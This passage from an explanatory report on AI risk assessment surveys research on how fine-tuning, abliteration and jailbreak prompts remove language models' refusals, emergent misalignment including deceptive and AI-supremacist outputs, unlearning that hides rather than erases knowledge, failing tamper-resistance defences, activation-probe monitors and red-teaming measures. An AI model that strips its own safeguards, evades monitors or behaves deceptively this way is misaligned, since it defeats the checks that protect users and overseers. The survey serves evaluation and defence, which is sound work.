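The evidence on fine-tuning with harmless data is more mixed than the evidence on attacks. Qi and colleagues saw refusals weaken with every harmless dataset they tried. Pelrine and colleagues found that Alpaca alone had almost no effect on GPT-4, while 100 harmless answers from a safety dataset had a very large effect. Murphy and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on only harmless data as a baseline, and found little harmful behaviour at any learning rate or length of training they tested.

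*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a clearer loss of safeguards from training on harmless data. The researchers tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B with low-rank adapters on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Refusals weakened substantially in both models, although less than after training on harmful data.

Training settings explain part of this variation. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates, which make each adjustment of the weights larger, and smaller batches, which base each adjustment on fewer examples, generally did more damage. The choice of examples also matters. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), He and colleagues showed in 2024 that harmless examples do more damage when they resemble harmful ones inside the model. An attacker could choose harmless data for that purpose, so the absence of harmful content in a dataset is weak evidence that the resulting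 model is safe.

### Why refusals are lost so easily

A language model writes its answer one word fragment at a time, each depending on those before it. An answer that begins with an apology usually continues as a refusal, and one that begins with agreement usually goes on to help. If safety training mainly changes the odds of those opening words, further training can undo it by changing very little. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists this among the main explanations and credits it to a 2025 paper by Qi and colleagues, where training that held the opening words nearly fixed preserved more of the model's safety.

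The persona experiment fits this explanation, since its examples trained the model to open with agreement. But the opening words cannot be the full explanation, because the original GPT-4 refused harmful requests even when the prompt supplied the start of a compliant answer. This test is imperfect, since those words were in the user's message and not in the model's own answer. Kazdan and colleagues have also trained models to begin by refusing and then comply, which defeats defences that protect only the first words.

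Another explanation is that refusal depends on so little of the model's internal activity that it is presumably easy to disturb by accident. A model's activations at any one layer can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in a range of open chat models depended largely on a single direction in that space. Cancelling the direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

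A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning still seems to recognise them. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* tested simple detectors that read a tuned model's activations. The detectors could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after the model had stopped refusing, and detectors built on some tuned versions worked on others. The information was spread widely through the activations, with at least the first 100 mutually perpendicular directions each containing enough of it for perfect classification.

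*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that this happens because harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the output side of the model that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. It argues that this explains both why refusals break so easily and why developers can restore them. *RefusalGuard* adds evidence from an intervention, a training method that preserves the internal structure refusals depend on. Models trained with it kept far more of their refusals, whether they were trained on the mathematics problems or on harmful data. This is good evidence for small open models, but it is unclear how far it applies to the largest closed ones.

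The oldest explanation for why fine-tuning weakens safeguards is forgetting. Neural networks often lose behaviour that is missing from new training data, and a customer's dataset rarely contains refusals. A related idea is that a model sees few safety examples compared with the text it first learned from, so further training pulls it back towards its earlier behaviour. Pelrine and colleagues mention Jain and colleagues' proposal that fine-tuning puts only a thin wrapper around a model. If so, later training would replace a safety wrapper with a neutral one.

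If fine-tuning weakens safeguards because the model forgets its safety training, mixing examples of refusals into the fine-tuning data should help, and it partly does. Qi and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5. Adding 100 refusals to 100 harmful examples cut the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, and adding 10 refusals to the persona examples cut it from 87.3% to 13.0%. With the Alpaca dataset, the rate fell from 31.8% to about 20% and stayed there however many refusals the researchers added. None of the mixtures restored the model's original level of safety.

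Forgetting does not easily explain the GPT-4 results, however. If training on any new data made a model forget to refuse, 1,000 Alpaca examples should have weakened refusals more than 100 examples from a safety dataset, yet they had almost no effect. The smaller set included harmless answers to loaded questions, such as whether people of a certain nationality are uncivilised, and these may have trained the model to engage with the kind of request it would otherwise decline. *Safety Offset Learning* investigates this possibility by pairing harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses with harmless answers, and examining when the new willingness to answer extends to harmful requests.

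The three explanations are compatible, and researchers have proposed others, including the disproportionate effect of a few outlying examples and the shape of the mathematical landscape in which training takes place. Providers can't yet use any of them to predict reliably, before training, which customer's dataset will damage a model's refusals, so for now they have to test the tuned model.

### Emergent misalignment

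In the experiments above, fine-tuning made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a different failure, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answers containing code with undisclosed security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to code, the tuned model gave malicious advice, tried to deceive, and claimed that AI should enslave humans. It behaved in these ways about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original GPT-4o practically never did.

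The effect disappeared when the user in each training example asked for insecure code for a computer security class, even though the code was just as flawed. This suggests that the model had learned something about the intent behind the answers, not just a habit of writing bad code. In another version, the training examples contained a trigger phrase, and the model misbehaved only when that phrase was present. Murphy and colleagues compare this to their own finding that triggers in the training data made their attacks more severe and harder to notice.

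Other groups reproduced the effect in 2025. Turner and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, including models with as few as half a billion weights. Researchers at OpenAI produced it through reinforcement learning on a reasoning model, and found that a few hundred good examples were enough to reverse it. The effect is well established, but the 20% figure is not a general rate, because it comes from questions chosen to bring the behaviour out.

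Emergent misalignment adds less to the risk of a weapons project than lost refusals do. Betley and colleagues found that their models behaved differently from jailbroken ones and were inconsistent, sometimes acting quite normally, which makes them poor tools for someone trying to build a weapon. Emergent misalignment is a greater danger to people who use a customer's product in good faith. Because a tuned model can pass a test of refusals and still be unsafe in this way, testing also needs to include open-ended questions.

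### From lost refusals to real risk

Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards usually leaves most of its capability intact. This matters because an attacker gains little from a model that complies but can no longer give competent answers. Zhan and colleagues found that GPT-4's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 82.0% to 81.3% after fine-tuning, and its largest loss on any of five benchmarks was three percentage points. Murphy and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on 570 MMLU questions after jailbreak-tuning. Three performed about as well as before, and GPT-4.1 mini got worse.

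Jailbreak prompts that make a model more willing to answer usually also make its answers worse. Murphy and colleagues cite an evaluation of 38 jailbreaks in which only two achieved meaningful success while keeping the model reasonably capable. Someone who can fine-tune a model may therefore end up with a more useful one than someone who can only prompt it, so an assessor should not use the results of prompt attacks to estimate the risk from fine-tuning.

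Fine-tuning can damage a model's capabilities, and a study that ignores this can exaggerate the risk. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their requirement that a model keep 90% of its general ability, some models scored as extremely harmful on StrongREJECT even though their capabilities had badly deteriorated. One general benchmark seems to be a reasonable check for this. When the score on their main test fell by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. A developer worried about biological weapons would still want to test the model's biology capabilities separately.

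A bigger problem is that the harmfulness scores don't reliably measure how dangerous an answer is. The 520 requests that Pelrine and colleagues used include one for a social media post that encourages drunk driving, and answering it counts as much as answering a request about explosives. Zhan and colleagues counted partly harmful answers as successes. StrongREJECT is stricter because it rates how specific and convincing an answer is, but it doesn't check whether the answer is correct, so convincing instructions that wouldn't work can get a high score. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that a public test of truly dangerous help could itself serve as an instruction manual.

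A score of 0.9 is therefore good evidence that the refusals are gone, but not that the model provides uplift. Training on 100 question-and-answer pairs probably doesn't teach a model much chemistry. It mostly makes the model willing to share what it already knew, so the same attack is far more serious on a model with expert knowledge of virology than it was on GPT-3.5. Murphy and colleagues recommend that before releasing any fine-tunable model, companies show that it could not cause severe harm even if all its safeguards failed.

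On a hosted service, the provider can still check the tuned model's inputs and outputs. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* compared three types of monitor on attacks in which customers train a model to converse in ciphers. The first was a separate, unmodified model that read the text. The second was the tuned model itself, prompted to judge the request, which is risky because the attacker controlled its training. The third was a probe on the model's activations, like the first stage of Fable 5's cyber safeguard. The probes detected the attacks with more than 99% accuracy, even when the ciphers were not in their training data, and did better than the other two monitors at every false-alarm rate.

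This is encouraging, but the researchers did not test their probes against every kind of covert attack, and *Trojan-Speak* (2026) reports that adversarial fine-tuning can also defeat external classifiers built on language models. Red-teamers' estimates from the chat app may therefore understate the chance that an attacker who can also fine-tune the model will get past a classifier.

False alarms limit what a monitor can do even when its accuracy is high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests it flags 99 of the 100 harmful ones along with

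0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 9,999

harmless ones, so only about 1% of its flags are correct. A provider could use such a flag to start a closer check, but it could hardly close a customer's account on the strength of one.

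## Measuring what the model can do with its safeguards removed

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so an assessor needs to know what the model could do without them. The assessor should measure this before testing individual routes, because it shows how much harm the safeguards on each route have to prevent. For example, a jailbreak in the chat app could contribute to a catastrophe if the model without refusals gives a lot of help with a biological weapon, but would mostly be an embarrassment if it gives little real help.

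Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's abilities. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers did too little to elicit it, and they can't tell which from the score alone. Testers have to choose how to remove the refusals, whether to train the model for the dangerous task, which tools to give it and how much to spend.

### Removing the refusals

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it released in August 2025, show how refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave the model long-answer questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. The ordinary model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After OpenAI trained the model not to refuse and gave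 it further training in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

A developer can obtain a helpful-only model by keeping a copy from before refusal training, but it may also lack later training that makes a model competent. The developer can instead train the finished model to comply, as Wallace and colleagues did using reinforcement learning that rewarded answers to unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

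The method used to remove a model's safeguards affects how capable it appears. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods on open-weight models. Fine-tuning typically made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with smaller losses in larger models. Cancelling the direction in the model's activations that refusal depends on left the quality of the answers almost unchanged. An assessor should try more than one method and use the least damaged version, since damage from the removal makes the model look less dangerous than it is.

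Multiple-choice questions also allow a shortcut, in which the toolkit compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D as its first word and takes the most probable letter as the answer. This works even if the model would have refused to answer, but it tests only knowledge, not the ability to write a usable plan.

### How hard to try

A helpful-only model will answer anyone who asks, but a skilled attacker can go further by training it for the dangerous task and connecting it to tools. The assessor has to decide how much of this to imitate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) counted an ability towards the ASL-3 level if further work costing less than 1% of the total training cost could bring it out. It assumed that this work would use the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time, including scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, act and retry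 over many steps.

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the limit would be $1 million. The limit is a small fraction of the training cost because a thief would get the trained model for free and pay only to modify it. The rule also gives testers a stopping point. They need one because, as Anthropic acknowledged, nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a generative model can do.

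The percentage is a crude guide, however. A model that cost $10 million would get a test budget of only $100,000, although the attackers interested in it might be as rich as those interested in a more expensive model. A government that stole the weights could spend far more than 1%. It would be better for the developer to base the budget on the attackers it is worried about, with 1% as a minimum.

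Fine-tuning and tools also improve after a test, so Anthropic planned to repeat its tests every three months. It also planned to retest whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It set its warning thresholds below the capability level it feared, with a margin meant to equal a sixfold increase in effective compute. If a later test showed that the company had underestimated a deployed model, it would stop offering the model to new customers and review existing uses. These measures would not reduce the risk from weights that other people already have.

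A report on a test of the model with its safeguards removed should state how much money, expert time and training data the testers used, what tools they had, and how many attempts they made. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a finding of "no dangerous capability" came after a year of work or an afternoon.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The gpt-oss study is a rare published example of a developer attacking its own model in this way before releasing the weights. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train the released one much further. To simulate the attacker, they used the training software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning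 models, and called the method malicious fine-tuning.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while answering public and private sets of biology questions. Early tests showed that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI therefore used o3, one of its closed models, to insert errors into existing protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

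For cybersecurity, the researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They gave the model a command line and a browser but blocked websites with solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges out of training and saved them for the final test.

OpenAI had judged o3 below High, the level in its Preparedness Framework at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it should be below High too. For biology, the researchers compared it with a helpful-only version of o3. They also tested three open-weight models from other companies, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see whether gpt-oss would add anything to what attackers could already download.

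| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten knowledge of people who work in the field | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
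| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols from experts' own lab work | Worse | Clearly better |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, worked with OpenAI on four further tests. On average, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

The cyber training raised scores on the professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks that require a long chain of steps, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. The model had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals did not improve its scores. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source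 code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI then released the original weights but not those of the maliciously fine-tuned versions.

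The design is much better than testing only the version that refuses, and it assumes a capable attacker. But "worst-case" is an overstatement. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and patchy, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolding was simple, although other researchers had improved cyber results with systems that divide work among several agents. They also did not try restoring the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

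The researchers checked whether more effort of the same kind would help. In biology, letting several copies of the model vote on an answer brought no improvement. In cybersecurity, neither training on successful solutions nor having the model choose among several possible next steps improved results by more than four percentage points. This suggests they were near the limit of those methods, though a different method invented later might achieve more.

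The conclusion also depends heavily on OpenAI's own judgement that o3 was below High, and any error in that judgement would carry over to gpt-oss. Most of the tests measure harmless skills that a weapons project would need, and good scores on them don't show how far a novice would get in a laboratory. The cyber result describes a model from 2025. Less than a year later, Mythos 5 was producing working exploits for most of a set of Firefox flaws, so a finding that an older model failed to persist through long tasks is no reassurance about a newer one.

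### Tampering as a check on prompt attacks

Altering a model can also reveal how much a prompt attack might extract from it. A successful prompt shows that the model can do at least that much harm, but failed prompts can't rule out more, because nobody can try every prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether changing a model's weights or activations gives a more cautious estimate.

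The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Unlearning is training meant to erase a particular kind of knowledge, in this case biology with dangerous uses. They saved several versions during training, which gave them 65 models. They attacked each model with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, then measured its accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of this knowledge where random guessing scores about 0.25. The table shows five of the models.

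| Model | Accuracy before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Representation Rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

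Testing the third model in the table with prompts alone would have suggested that the knowledge was practically gone, but tampering restored nearly all of it. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. One step is surely too little to teach a model biology, so unlearning must have hidden the knowledge without erasing it. TAR resisted tampering best, but it also left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

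The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then contributed a prompt attack that it kept secret from the researchers who built the defences. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65. A developer that keeps its weights private can therefore use fine-tuning to estimate what future jailbreaks might extract from its model.

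The estimate is cautious but not a guaranteed maximum. Fine-tuning fell short on five models in the second comparison, and on the original Llama the best prompt attack scored slightly higher than the best tampering attack. All the models also descend from one small model. Che and colleagues got broadly similar results when they tried to make nine refusal-trained models comply with harmful requests, but those models were also versions of the same Llama.

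### When other people have the weights

For released or stolen weights, measuring what the model can do without safeguards is nearly the whole assessment. Dombrowski and colleagues sort safeguards into limits on what a model knows, training that makes it refuse, controls around the model such as filters, and rules about who may use it. Only the limits on knowledge still hold back someone who has the weights. The developer also cannot patch a jailbreak later, because it will still work on copies people already have.

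The assessor still has to judge who will have the model and what they want. Released weights reach everyone at once, whereas a thief may keep stolen weights secret. Release also makes the attacker's skill less important. Wallace and colleagues point out that a novice probably could not have assembled their training data, but a novice can use a version that someone more capable has altered and published. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. An assessor should therefore assume that novices will use the best altered version anyone is likely to publish.

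Dombrowski and colleagues propose a number for the difference that safeguards make. They multiply a model's accuracy on WMDP by the share of dangerous requests it complies with:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

The safety gap is this score after removing the safeguards minus the score before. Suppose a model answers 85% of the knowledge questions correctly, and removing its safeguards raises its compliance from 5% to 95%. Its score rises from about 0.04 to about 0.81, a gap of 0.77.

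They applied this to Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Accuracy in biology rose with size, from about 55% to 85%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy but raised compliance, usually from below 5%, to as much as 95%. With the safeguards on, the score stayed roughly constant as size increased, because the larger models still refused. With the safeguards off, it kept rising with size, so tests of the refusing versions would have missed the growth in risk. The pattern also appeared in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models.

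The formula is a rough proxy. It combines the knowledge a model shows on harmless questions with its willingness to answer harmful ones, and assumes the model would be equally competent at both. A model that knew nothing and complied with everything would still score about 0.25 by guessing. The measure is useful for comparing versions of one model, but a score of 0.8 does not mean the model can take someone 80% of the way to a weapon.

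Developers of open-weight models had published little evidence of this kind by 2025. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in public documents that Meta or Alibaba had tested their models after removing the safeguards, and DeepSeek had published no safety evaluations for R1. These companies may have run private tests, but an outside assessor can't count results they haven't shown.

### Safeguards designed to survive tampering

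Released weights would be less dangerous if refusals were hard to remove, and researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make removing them harder. TAR, the method in the last row of the table above, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the model learns to keep refusing after them. A newer method, SEAM, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities.

In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues applied seven such defences to three models with about 8 billion weights and then attacked the defended models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. The published TAR version of Llama 3 had the lowest worst-case harmfulness, but its score on a general knowledge test had dropped from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Larger models were also vulnerable in preliminary tests, where fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples raised the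 StrongREJECT score to 0.86 for a model with 32 billion weights and 0.93 for one with 70 billion.

Some defences did better against a weaker attacker. Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, and adjusted the settings of a defence called Booster to suit it. On Qwen3-8B, the adjustment lowered the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The full-strength attack still raised the score to at least 0.82. A provider that controls how customers train may therefore benefit from these defences, but a developer releasing weights cannot limit attackers to 64 steps.

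An attacker may not need to train the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried two well-known methods on protected models. One supplies the first words of a compliant answer. The other, abliteration, edits the weights to cancel the direction that refusal depends on. Supplying the first words raised the share of successful attacks by only a few points in most of the tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Abliteration raised it much more on three sets of harmful requests.

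| Protection on Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

The SEAM model also kept most of its ability after abliteration, scoring 61.5% on a broad knowledge test compared with 63.0% before. SEAM was designed to resist attackers who train the model, but this attack involved no training.

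These percentages somewhat overstate the attack's effect. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 settings for each request and counted a success if any one of them worked, while the figures before the attack come from a single attempt. But attackers with the weights can retry as often as they like, and ten well-chosen settings achieved on average 85% of the full success rate. The TAR results are less certain. Another table in the same paper gives 77% instead of 33% for HarmBench, so TAR may have resisted abliteration fairly well or hardly at all on that test.

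Kuo and colleagues also trained models to withstand abliteration. Combined with TAR, this training reduced the success rate of abliteration to 67% and that of fine-tuning to 43%, which is still far too high for a model with dangerous knowledge. An assessor should give a tamper-resistant safeguard no credit on released weights until people who did not build it have attacked it by several methods, including ones that need few resources.

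### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

All these defences are meant to stop a model from using knowledge it already has. Another approach is to keep harmful knowledge out by filtering the text the model is first trained on. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Ignorance* that such filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Removing refusals gains an attacker little if the model has no dangerous knowledge, and Kuo and colleagues likewise conclude that robust safety will require eliminating the harmful knowledge itself.

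OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is poor evidence against a filter that removes nearly everything on a subject. The company had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in the model's training data. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction and did about as well on general tests, and found no substantial difference in biology. But halving is a weak form of filtering, since a fact that appears in a thousand documents still appears in five hundred. The two models also differed in ways other than the filtering.

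The more serious doubt about filtering is that someone with the weights can train the model on the missing documents or give it a browser to find them. That takes more work and expertise than removing refusals, but a government or a well-funded group could do it. A test of a filtered model should therefore include both further training on the missing subject and access to the web. Independent testers should run it, because self-testing in this field has a bad record. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps or more, but the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when others attacked them.

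Filtering training data also affects the other access routes, because they usually share the same weights. A developer can switch off a classifier for vetted virologists, but it can't undo filtering for them in the same way, because the model never learned the filtered material. A company that wants to release weights and also serve those virologists may have to train two models, and it has to decide this before the expensive part of training begins.

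### If comparable models are already available

Developers of open-weight models often argue that a release adds little risk when attackers can already download something similar. This argument concerns marginal risk, the increase over the risk that already exists, rather than absolute risk, the total harm the model could enable. OpenAI gave this argument considerable weight with gpt-oss. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released version, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

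The argument is sound within limits, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one is already freely available. The comparison was also stricter on gpt-oss than on the other models, because the researchers did not maliciously fine-tune those and so probably underestimated what they could do.

But the results were less uniform than this conclusion suggests. Gpt-oss did clearly better than its rivals at troubleshooting unpublished protocols, even before malicious fine-tuning. That test came from experts' own laboratory work and its answers were not online, so it is arguably the best of the four. Some results also had margins of error several points wide, which could hide a real difference of a few points. Wallace and colleagues add that test scores don't measure other things that make a model useful to an attacker, such as how easy it is to fine-tune.

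Small increases also add up. If ten developers, one after another, each release a model 3 points better than the best one available, each can truthfully call its increase marginal, yet the last model is 30 points above the starting point. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Anthropic's 2023 policy had already ruled out the marginal-increase argument by excluding other companies' language models from the baseline for measuring risk, in order to avoid a "race to the bottom". The policy allowed a model's level to be lowered if defences improved or the dangerous information became more widely available, but not because a competitor had been reckless.

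The stricter rule can stop a developer from releasing a useful model even when the harm is already possible without that model, but it seems right for the most severe harms. OpenAI said it gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss because it could do so little after releasing the weights, but that is also a strong reason to be careful about total risk. A reasonable compromise is to set an absolute limit that no release may exceed, whatever competitors have done, and to use marginal comparisons only for models below it.

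### What outside evaluators need

Most of these measurements are impossible with black-box access, where an evaluator can only send prompts and read answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that evaluators need more access than this. In the unlearning experiments, for example, an evaluator using prompts alone would have cleared models that a few steps of fine-tuning made dangerous again.

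*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Such access provides evidence about how the actual system behaves, works for any kind of model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. These are good reasons to use it for the chat app and the API, where attackers have the same access. The paper leaves open when auditors need deeper access, but they surely need it to measure what a model can do without its safeguards.

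To test a model without its safeguards, evaluators need a helpful-only version, permission to fine-tune it, the tools an attacker would use, and enough time before release for the results to matter. To disable refusals directly inside the model, they also need access to its activations or weights. They may not need their own copy of the weights if the developer runs their training jobs on its own servers and lets them choose the data and methods. This arrangement would limit the risk of theft.

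The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A signatory is exempt if it can show that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption deserves scrutiny when the evidence of similar safety comes from tests of models that still refuse harmful requests.

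The Code is voluntary, but the law behind it is binding. The European Commission describes the Code's safety chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the law from August 2, 2026, including by requesting access to models.

Developers decide what access evaluators get. Anthropic gives some of them versions without harmlessness training. SecureBio's tests included the maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss, but OpenAI had chosen how to train it. An assessor who reads that outsiders tested a model should ask which version they had, whether they could fine-tune it themselves, and when they got it. Evaluators everywhere got full access to gpt-oss's weights on the day of release, too late for their findings to affect the decision to release them.

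## Red-teaming the chat and API routes

Once the assessor knows what the model can do without safeguards, they test how much of that an attacker can get through the chat app and the API. Attackers can't change the weights through these routes, so they use prompts. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models and deployments. The assessor therefore has to make several choices before testing and publish them with the results.

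### Designing the test

The assessor starts by choosing which attacker to imitate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes different attackers for biology and cybersecurity. Someone seeking a biological weapon would probably need tailored help with many steps, so frequent refusals and bans would slow them down. In cybersecurity, OpenAI worries about criminal groups and mid-tier states breaking into industrial control systems or banks, and about moderately skilled people attacking large numbers of poorly protected targets. The assessor needs a long series of related questions to imitate the biological attacker and an agent with tools to imitate a hacker.

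Testers then need every control that a real user of the route has. On the API, that includes the system prompt, the conversation history, sampling settings, and often how long the model reasons before it answers. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) mostly ran models at or near their highest reasoning setting and called this conservative, because it tests each model close to its most robust. That is fair for comparing companies, but an assessor of a single model should also test the lowest setting on offer, since an attacker can choose it.

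Some developers give testers grey-box access, which lets them see more of the system than any customer can. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let outside red-teamers read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and see in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. This helps a developer find and fix weaknesses quickly, but the time testers needed is not a direct measure of how long a real attacker would need.

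The harmful tasks should match what the developer intends to block. Anthropic sorts cyber activity into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, according to SecurityBrief UK, and Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the first two. Anthropic also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A tester who gets an answer to one of those has found a gap in the margin but has not obtained dangerous help.

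A request that is harmful only because of the user's stated purpose is a poor test, since an attacker can leave the purpose out. Timm and colleagues therefore wrote 180 technical requests whose content is dangerous in itself, and had two subject experts review each one. They added 180 plainer requests with obvious harmful intent, and a jailbreak had to work across both sets.

Graders then have to decide which answers count as help. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers used a language model as the grader and gave it a rubric for each question, listing the topics a full answer would cover. The grader checks how many of those topics the answer covers, whether it uses the key terms correctly, and whether it gives concrete steps. It grades the whole answer, so useful instructions aren't counted as a refusal just because they follow an apology. People should check a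 sample of the grades. MLCommons, an industry consortium, warns that the graders in version 0.5 of its public jailbreak benchmark still make too many errors for high-stakes decisions.

Finally, before testing starts, the assessor has to set the budget in hours, attempts and money, and define failure, because the definition can decide the verdict. In Anthropic's January 2026 tests, described below, one attack got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in substantial detail, but none got it to answer all eight. The system therefore failed if six answers were enough to count as failure, but passed if all eight were required.

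### Choosing a measure

The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer. This rate depends heavily on which attacks the testers include. If 999 of 1,000 attacks never work and one works on every request, the average success rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who finds the one that works can get a harmful answer to every request.

Counting universal jailbreaks avoids this problem but creates others. Ten successful jailbreaks may be small variations on one idea, which a single fix would stop. Studies also define "universal" differently, so their counts can't be compared. Timm and colleagues require success on at least 75% of the requests in a domain, while Anthropic's researchers have used the term for attacks that work on a majority of the target questions.

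The time or money needed to find a universal jailbreak is closer to what matters to an attacker. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies reported that the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, though testers still broke every system. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak (capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance), and Davies attributes the gains to engineering effort. The time needed also depends on the testers' skill, tools and access, so the figure means little unless the report describes them.

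None of these measures shows how good the help was. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having Claude Opus 4 answer graduate-level science questions under two jailbreaks that had beaten Anthropic's older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one jailbreak and 49% with the other. An attacker using either would have received much worse advice than the model could give.

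Assessors can't count on that loss, however. OpenAI tested its strongest automatically discovered jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The most useful result to report is probably how much effort it takes to obtain help of a stated quality, along with the success rate and the number of distinct jailbreaks.

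### Why chat, API and agents need separate runs

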